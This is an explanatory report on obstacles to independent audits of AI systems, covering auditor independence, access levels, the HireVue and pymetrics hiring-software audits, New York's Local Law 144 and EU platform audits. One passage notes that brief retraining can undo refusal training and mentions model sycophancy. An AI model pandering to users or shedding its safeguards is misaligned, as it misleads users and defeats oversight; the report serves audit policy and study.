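# Barriers to Independent AI Audits of Private Companies, and Ways to Overcome Them

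## What an independent AI audit is and what can compromise it

An independent AI audit is an examination of a company's AI system, or of how the company builds and runs it, by someone the company does not control. The idea comes largely from finance, where outside auditors check company accounts so that investors need not rely on a company's own claims about its profits. New York City now requires bias audits of hiring software, the European Union requires audits of very large online platforms, and some developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" developers) invite outsiders to test their systems. In all of these settings, the audited company (the "auditee") holds the system and the data. It can often also choose and pay the auditor, limit what the auditor sees, and decide what the public reads.

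### What counts as an audit

An audit checks a product's real behavior against "clearly articulated expectations, standards and claims", according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in finance, medicine, environmental protection and other fields. The expectation may be a law, a technical standard or the company's own promise. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have carried out audits under the New York law, add in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, because regulators and customers need something they can act on.

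Open-ended testing has no such standard. A red team (people who attack a system to find its faults) may spend a week trying to coax dangerous instructions out of a chatbot and find problems nobody had thought to list. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-rights nonprofit, Bogen (2025) places such work at the exploratory end of a scale, with tests against one defined metric at the other end. Exploration is better at finding unforeseen harms, while a test against a fixed threshold is better at forcing a repair or keeping a product off the market. Bogen warns policymakers not to sacrifice broader inquiry for that precision.

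*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of frontier developers verify whether particular claims are true and evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities would rest on non-public information, so a good score on a public benchmark would not count as an audit in this sense.

### Who audits, and on whose terms

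A company's check of its own product is called a first-party audit. A second-party audit comes from a customer, or from someone the customer hires, as when a city tests face-recognition software before buying it. A third-party audit comes from a body that is neither the company nor its customer. Raji and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which in 2018 engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. So the company being audited may still hire and pay a third-party auditor.

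Audits also differ in whether the company agrees to them. In a cooperative audit, the company consents and grants some access. Adversarial auditors work without its consent, using public access, test accounts or data that users donate. The news organization ProPublica worked this way when it analyzed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants. Some specialists don't call such work an "audit" because the investigators lack formal access, though Lam and colleagues concede that the literature widely cites these investigations as exemplary audits. Adversarial auditors have no obligations to the company, but they see only what an outsider can see. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes the choice between the two approaches as a trade-off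 between access and credibility.

The label "third-party" is weak evidence that an audit is independent. The hiring-software company pymetrics had the researchers Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove examine its code and test the software on deliberately biased data, and it marketed the published study as a "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that many members of the academic community in which the study appeared objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Raji and colleagues add that the company helped to frame the questions. The tests may well have been sound, and the team published its methods and results in full, which few auditors do. But readers cannot know which questions an auditor with no ties to the company would have asked.

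Raji and colleagues write that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it either has no contract with the auditee or is paid by the auditee under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Most disputes about AI audits concern whether such safeguards exist and whether they work.

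Raji and colleagues divide the design of any audit system into five categories: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (access and legal protection), professional standards, and what happens after the audit. The main barriers to AI audits fall into these categories.

### Scope

A vague audit question protects the auditee because no answer to it can be wrong. Instead of asking "Is there bias?", Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. But a precise question can also mislead if the auditee chooses it. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit and controlled its scope. A frontier developer maintains many models and versions at once, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can truthfully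 clear the flagship product while a riskier internal system goes unexamined. Such a report misleads anyone who reads it as a verdict on the company, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Selection and payment

Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company selects and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues tabulated ten third-party audit schemes in the United States, from toy safety to nursing homes, and six of them, including the audit of company accounts, use this model. But all six require an accredited auditor, meaning one whom an official body has recognized beforehand. AI auditing has mostly adopted the payment arrangement without requiring accreditation.

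Even so, the evidence from older fields is discouraging. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. In a randomized trial in India, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the plants they inspected. Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company chooses or replaces an auditor to get a favorable report.

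A fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds seems an obvious cure. Brundage and colleagues support it and consider it insufficient, since the auditor may still fear for future work or continued access. A small calculation, with invented figures and from no published source, makes the point. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and the client would prefer a clean report. Honesty pays, financially, only if

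p × L > q × F

where p is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, L the auditor's loss if that happens, q the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, and F the value of that client's future fees. Let p be 0.05 and L $10 million: the false report costs the auditor $0.5 million on average. Let q be 0.5 and F $2 million: the honest report costs $1 million. The false report pays, although today's fee is the same either way.

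If someone else repeats a sample of the auditor's measurements (a back-check) and so raises p to 0.2, the expected loss from lying rises to $2 million and honesty becomes the better financial choice. The tipping point is p = 0.1. If p stays at 0.05, heavier liability would have to raise L above $20 million to have the same effect. Alternatively, if the client has no say over the auditor's next appointment, q falls to zero and an honest report costs the auditor nothing, which removes the financial conflict.

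The inequality leaves out several factors. Professional ethics keep some auditors honest even when lying would be profitable. Unconscious bias can have the opposite effect. An auditor who has spent months among a client's staff may come to interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favor without weighing the gains and risks, and the threat of exposure does little to prevent errors the auditor doesn't notice. A reputation for leniency may also attract other clients, which makes a false report worth more than the inequality implies. Unpaid evaluators also have something like an F if their standing depends on the company granting them access again. Where access is shallow or standards are vague, p may be close to zero because nobody can show that a clean report was false.

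*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends early access for auditors that the developer did not choose. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors. It expects this to reduce conflicts of interest, though some would remain if the auditor sold the same company other services. The drawbacks are that the extra bureaucracy might cause delays and that private appointees might see less than a public authority with legal powers could.

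### Access and legal exposure

The more of a system an auditor can access, the more they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the following levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Attacks that use those probabilities |
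| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model's internals but cannot copy them | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training of the model |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, results of internal tests | Checks on how the company built and tested the system |

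Black-box testing is weak partly because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try, so a finite set of queries can reveal a fault but cannot establish that none exists. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them, whereas access to the internals lets the auditor check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. Finding no such representation is better evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of sample chats. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

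Auditors also benefit from being able to train a model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have shown that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor who is only allowed to send queries could miss an ability that someone who stole the model would recover quickly.

Companies object that deep access could leak trade secrets and the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or on site in a secure room, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They concede that nobody has yet built an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. When they wrote in early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Two years earlier, Raji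 and colleagues had studied audits of algorithmic systems in general and judged the lack of access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. Every established audit scheme they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information.

People who audit a company without its consent also face legal risk. Automatically collecting data from a website often breaches its terms of service, and companies have responded with legal threats. A journalist whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do". The usual proposal is a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action if they follow stated rules.

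### Standards, people and degrees of confidence

Without agreed criteria, two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and the audited company can hire whichever it prefers. Auditors can disagree even when they have established rules. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time. Training and peer review made them more consistent. But very detailed rules can lead auditors to check only the listed items and miss other problems. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that frontier AI had no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria.

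Qualified auditors are scarce. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few people to do the work. As a compromise, they would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the auditee and require other team members to disclose any they hold. In other industries, a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees counts as a possible threat to independence. A firm that specializes in frontier developers has so few potential clients that it could hardly stay under such a limit.

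Even competent and honest audits can differ in assurance, the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. Accounting recognizes two grades, limited and reasonable. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial statements. Under limited assurance, the auditor reports, in effect, that nothing came to light to suggest the company's statement is wrong. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers fuller evidence and concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects. A limited-assurance report that found no sign of the safeguards failing therefore does not establish that they work. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for frontier AI, and they note that a high-assurance audit can be unfavorable,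 since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### After the report, and before it

A company that receives a bad audit report can often keep it private or leave the problems unfixed. The best figures on this come from Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, who identified 438 people at 189 organizations in or near algorithmic auditing. They interviewed leading practitioners and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not carry out. Among the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 65 percent lacked any commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, 53 percent lacked the power to require changes before release, and 37 percent lacked the ability to publish. When asked for a link to audit results, only four of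 43 supplied one, and several cited confidentiality agreements. Only 7 percent used a standardized framework and set of tools.

No in-house auditor in the survey reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58 percent of second-party and 50 percent of third-party auditors did. In this survey, paid contractors count as second-party auditors, and only people with no contract with the auditee count as third-party. The percentages are based on very small groups, because the survey included only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, and not all of them answered this question. Most respondents were American.

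The auditors ranked two other obstacles highest: companies' refusal to agree to an audit and the cost of doing one. Several interviewees traced the refusals to lawyers. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, described legal teams who believe a company has some protection as long as it does not know how much its models discriminate. If that belief is common, audits that require a company's consent will tend to miss the companies with the most to hide. The respondents' first choice among 13 regulatory measures was a law requiring audits. Formal accreditation of auditors, which Raji and colleagues recommend based on evidence from other industries, was among the bottom three.

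## Bias audits of hiring software, voluntary and compulsory

Two sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, brought in outside auditors in 2020, when no law required them to. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires bias audits of such software. The law relies on a measure of bias that both companies were already using, and HireVue later commissioned an audit to comply with the law, so these cases give some idea of what a legal requirement adds to voluntary audits.

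### HireVue and ORCAA

Candidates who take HireVue's ready-made assessments answer interview questions on camera and play short psychological games. Algorithms turn the results into scores for eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited these assessments only for their use in screening early-career candidates, including students on campus. In this screening, the top-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) does not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict a particular client's outcomes, such as sales.

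HireVue and ORCAA give different accounts of how the audit's scope was chosen. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company would have accepted any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, which they then chose together. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" one. In both accounts HireVue had a say in which use case was audited, though limiting the audit to one may have been ORCAA's idea.

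ORCAA worked mainly through interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a fairness researcher how the assessments could fail and what that would mean for them. It then ranked the concerns with HireVue and read the company's documents on how it builds and tests its models. It did not look at the code or the training data, although Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited its access. It also took HireVue's word on which of the promised repairs were complete. ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" therefore relied largely on HireVue's own tests.

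The interviews did lead to one finding that a comparison of pass rates might have missed. HireVue was setting aside about 5 percent of recorded answers for human scoring because they contained too little for the algorithm to work with. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue closed the gap by having the algorithm score short answers too. ORCAA's report gives no figures on the scores those candidates now receive, so it is unclear whether they are better off.

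HireVue put the report on its website, but VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* notes that readers first had to sign a legal agreement. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the US think tank Brookings, calls it a nondisclosure agreement. In a press release that anyone could read, HireVue (2021) quoted the "work as advertised" finding and called the audited product "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

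HireVue said in its defense that it had published the report and that the release named the specific scenario. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterizing the result. The release did mention early-career candidates, but the word "representative" contradicts the auditor on the point most important to readers interested in HireVue's other products. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about the release reflected a lack of legal standards, and suggested that companies should have to disclose audit reports as listed companies disclose their accounts.

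### pymetrics and Northeastern University

Pymetrics screens job candidates by having them play twelve games. A model compares their play with that of a client's high-performing employees, typically 50 to 100 people, and recommends the candidates whose play is most similar. Pymetrics promised clients that every model met the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, before it was used.

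The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30% / 50% = 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is grounds to suspect and investigate a discriminatory effect, but it does not prove discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 does not rule it out.

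In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University tested the company's promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), report that they asked five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or gender as inputs?
- Could corrupted or deliberately biased data get an unfair model past the bias test?
- Would the company's procedures catch an employee who made a mistake or cheated?
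- Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test?

The team had far more access than ORCAA had used. It received internal documents, the source code, and the working files of seven completed client projects, including the full data for one of them. pymetrics picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months and added another because its client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing.

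The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or gender. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client, who might supply data from a demographically uniform workforce or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 people. They could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag.

The audit team found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and putting an unchecked model into use. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the team judged this reasonable protection.

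For the fifth question, the auditors examined how pymetrics handled missing data. The company filled gaps with the median value, even though some groups had more gaps than others and groups often played differently. The auditors repeated the bias test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model they examined still passed at all but the most selective cutoffs. They could not directly check whether the players in the company's bias-testing data resembled real applicants. Those players had all volunteered their race and gender, and the reassurance that they resembled applicants came from pymetrics' own study. The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed, subject to these and other stated limits.

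pymetrics paid in the form of a grant to the university, and the whole sum arrived before the team delivered its findings, so the company could not make the money depend on a good result. The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavorable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over the text. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report, which the audit team wrote alone. According to the later academic paper, the four pymetrics employees among its eight authors contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

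Wilson and colleagues argue that cooperating with a company gives independent experts access they would otherwise lack, while the company keeps control of its trade secrets. They also defend accepting payment for audits, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing.

The tests look careful, but pymetrics helped decide what they covered. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule, its way of measuring bias, its list of racial and gender groups, or its decision to test for bias only after training a model. They also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predict job performance because, as computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge.

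Excluding combined groups, such as Black women, can hide bias. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Men and women each have a selection rate of 40 percent, and so do Black and white applicants, so every ratio that the pymetrics audit considered would be 1.0. Yet Black women have an impact ratio of 30% / 50% = 0.6. The paper gives a legal reason for the exclusion. To make a model fairer, a company may have to accept less accurate predictions, and doing so for groups that the regulators do not recognize could expose it to a lawsuit. That reason is sensible for a company, but the exclusion left the auditors unable to report on a kind of bias that applicants might care about.

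Lam and colleagues class the study among audits done "without safeguards against conflicts of interest". This seems too harsh, since the team published a contract guaranteeing its right to report bad news, which few AI auditors have done. However, the safeguards protected the team's findings much more than its choice of questions. The team also assumed that pymetrics supplied the files in good faith, though a live demonstration gave some confirmation. Brookings recommends that auditors generally not assume this.

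The Brookings analysis rates the pymetrics audit as much more thorough than HireVue's and notes that the academics had other means of support, whereas ORCAA depended on selling audits. This fits the concern about the auditee-pays model. But with only two cases, the difference could equally come from the auditors' skills or from what each set out to do.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to a city office. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race, sex and the two combined, post the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

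*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, describes the required auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit. The employer still hires the auditor, so the prospect of being hired again evidently does not count as a financial stake. But the auditor has less room to please a client than in most audits, because the law requires ratios rather than an opinion and sets no pass mark.

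*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit may also leave out some historical data, such as data from particular time periods, if it discloses the omission.

The duty falls on employers because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. Vendors have therefore arranged audits for their customers. In January 2023 HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms under the new law. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reports that several employers may use the same audit if it includes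 their data. Frida Polli, a co-author of the pymetrics paper who had since moved to the vendor Harver, supported this approach because a change to her algorithm would affect all her clients.

### What a correct ratio leaves unexamined

An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly and still learn very little about whether the software is any good. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.0 for every large group, even though its choices would have nothing to do with who could do the job. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes audits that identify the assumptions behind a hiring tool. HireVue and pymetrics both assume that games or recorded answers reveal something about how well a person will work. ORCAA considered whether HireVue's models matched the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but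 a match would not establish that high scorers turn out to be good employees.

Sharing an audit among employers can also hide a problem at one of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a vendor pools the data of two clients. The larger has 900 male and 900 female applicants and selects half of each. The smaller has 100 of each and selects 50 men but only 20 women, a ratio of 0.4. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the published ratio is 0.94, which would badly mislead an applicant to the smaller company. *Null Compliance* found 18 employers with posted audits but only 13 distinct reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. According to the paper, the rules allow pooled data but still require each employer to publish its own report.

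The law also allows an audit to leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This exception has a sound statistical basis, since one extra hire from a group of five applicants moves the group's selection rate by 20 percentage points. But the published audits omitted 20 percent of impact ratios under this exception, mostly for indigenous groups, so an applicant from one of these groups may find no figure at all.

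The required audit covers race and sex but not age or disability. It would not have tested for the problem in the first algorithmic hiring case settled by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, in which software automatically rejected older applicants.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much the employer relies on it. The city's rules cover software that produces a score, ranking or similar output if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the score more weight than the interview therefore needs an audit, while another using identical software does not if it weighs the two equally. Outsiders cannot see this weighting, and the law provides no formal way to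 challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

For the *Null Compliance* study, 155 Cornell University students searched between October 24 and November 9, 2023, for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The research team checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

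| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leaned toward professional jobs because most of the employers in it had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers had also added employers already known to have posted audits to the list they sampled from, so the share in the table may be higher than among similar employers generally. However, the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

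The 18 employers that posted audits are about 5 percent of the 391, but that is the compliance rate only if the law covered all 391, and the number it covered is unknown. The rate would be 100 percent if the law covered only those 18, and 10 percent if it covered 180. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation unless someone knows that the employer needed one.

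An employer with no visible audit might not use such software, might have decided that its use is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the report somewhere obscure or be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer may also post an audit without accepting that the law covers its tool, as one did with a long disclaimer arguing that it was not covered.

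Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit business told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

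Part of the pattern has a more innocent explanation. pymetrics rejected or retrained any model that failed the four-fifths rule before a client could use it, and ORCAA reported that HireVue would not release an assessment with clear evidence of adverse impact. If vendors tune their products to keep ratios above 0.8, audits will find ratios above 0.8. This does not explain why some clients paid for audits and then withheld them. The interviews are good evidence that clients do this, but they do not show how often.

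Employers have a clear reason to withhold a bad result. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but federal discrimination law still applies, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the EEOC and to anyone considering a lawsuit. The city fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The researchers put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming the top fine for one violation every day, and note that a federal or private lawsuit could cost much more. A lawyer who thinks the city is unlikely to notice may well advise an employer not to publish.

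More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. That is still very few for a city of New York's size, though for the reasons above nobody can say how many there should be.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to *Null Compliance*, the department depended on complaints because the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Applicants were unlikely to complain about software they did not know an employer was using, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published in 2024.

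In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the state's auditors identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. That figure counts instances rather than companies, and the non-compliance is only potential because the same uncertainty about coverage applies. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing problems that a more careful reviewer could find.

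The Comptroller's office wrote in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. According to the law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller also called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

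According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the department agreed to adopt most of them. In January 2026 DLA Piper warned employers that they might face stricter enforcement. More inspections would raise the chance of catching an employer that hides an audit, but they would not clarify which employers need one.

*Null Compliance* suggests that the law apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove the easiest way to avoid the law, because it is much easier to check whether a scoring tool exists than how much weight a manager gives it. The paper also suggests a common public repository for audits, so that applicants could find them in one place. The repository would still not distinguish exempt employers from noncompliant ones unless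 every employer had to file something, even if only a signed statement that it uses no covered tool.

Another of their suggestions, a minimum permitted ratio, is riskier. It would give the audits legal consequences, but employers would also have more to lose by publishing a bad result. If they could still declare themselves exempt, more of them might do so.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. The law may therefore reduce the use of hiring software without producing an audit. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because the people who screen them instead may discriminate more than the software did, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

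## Compulsory audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires audits of services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these services, publishes a list of them. A missing report is therefore easy to spot, unlike in New York, where nobody can say how many employers need an audit. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) names two listed services, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, that had published no report by December 2025. KPMG is an accounting firm that audits some of the platforms itself, so its comparison of the reports is not neutral.

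### From the yearly audit to the platform's reply

Article 37 of the DSA requires each listed service to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a study of the first 19 platforms' audit reports, Zornetta (2026) calls this the first major attempt by regulators to systematically verify platforms' disclosures through outside auditors.

The auditor checks the company against the duties in the DSA's third chapter and any official codes of conduct it has signed. Several of these duties concern algorithms. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees) and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. It must not target advertisements using sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. Every year it must assess and reduce "systemic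 risks", including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health, and consider how its algorithms contribute to them. Many of the other duties have little to do with AI, such as publishing terms in every official EU language or, for marketplaces, collecting and verifying traders' details.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out how the audit works:

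1. The platform selects an auditor, after checking that the firm is independent and competent.
2. The two sign an agreement, which the auditor must attach to the report.
3. The platform hands over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance.
4. The auditor may demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to documents, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments.
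5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, with reasonable assurance: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
6. The auditor recommends improvements wherever the conclusion is not simply positive, and the platform publishes a reply, called an audit implementation report.

The platform may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons in its reply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a service that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty.

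The auditor's right of access is far stronger than anything in the New York law. It is broad enough for serious technical work, since the regulation mentions tests in simulated environments, automated data collection and adversarial testing. However, auditors need to test a platform's algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary, so an auditor who is easily satisfied can do much less.

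### Independence when the platform still chooses

Article 37 has three main safeguards against conflicts of interest. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. The same firm may audit a platform under the DSA for at most ten years in a row. The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

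These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest. The European Commission's regulation excludes a long list of consulting work, so a firm cannot design a platform's content-moderation controls and then certify them. But the platform still selects and pays the auditor, and can replace it after one unfavorable report, which puts up to ten years of fees at risk. The platform is also the first to check whether its auditor is independent.

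The regulation also says that the ban on other services should not exclude firms that have audited a company's financial accounts. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that this sentence was not in the draft. They read it as an invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which dominate the auditing of large companies' accounts. They ask whether such a firm would hesitate to publish a negative report on the recommender system of a company whose accounts it also audits.

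Terzis and colleagues' second objection is that judging a platform's effect on elections or teenagers requires new methods and some contestable judgments, whereas accounting firms make their money from standardized procedures that they can repeat for every client. Article 37 also allows auditors to leave out elements that they could not audit, if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues expected auditors to use this clause to avoid the hardest social questions. They also worried that small specialist firms would become subcontractors to large ones, which would decide how much of the specialists' criticism reached the final report.

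There is still a good case for using the large firms. They have established methods for collecting evidence, such as inspecting records, interviewing managers, obtaining confirmation from outsiders and repeating a procedure to see if it works. They have enough staff to check dozens of duties at several services at once. Because they have many clients, they depend less on any one of them than a small consultancy does, and they risk their money and reputation if somebody sues. The audit of X, formerly Twitter, lends some support to the point about staff. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) reports that planned "substantive testing" of X's recommender systems could not go ahead for lack of audit resources.

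### What the first two rounds found

The first reports appeared in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the auditors of the eight social media platforms: EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI audited X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits across all 19 services. In the second round, published a year later, only X and the marketplace AliExpress had changed auditors.

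KPMG's analysis gives the results of both rounds:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |

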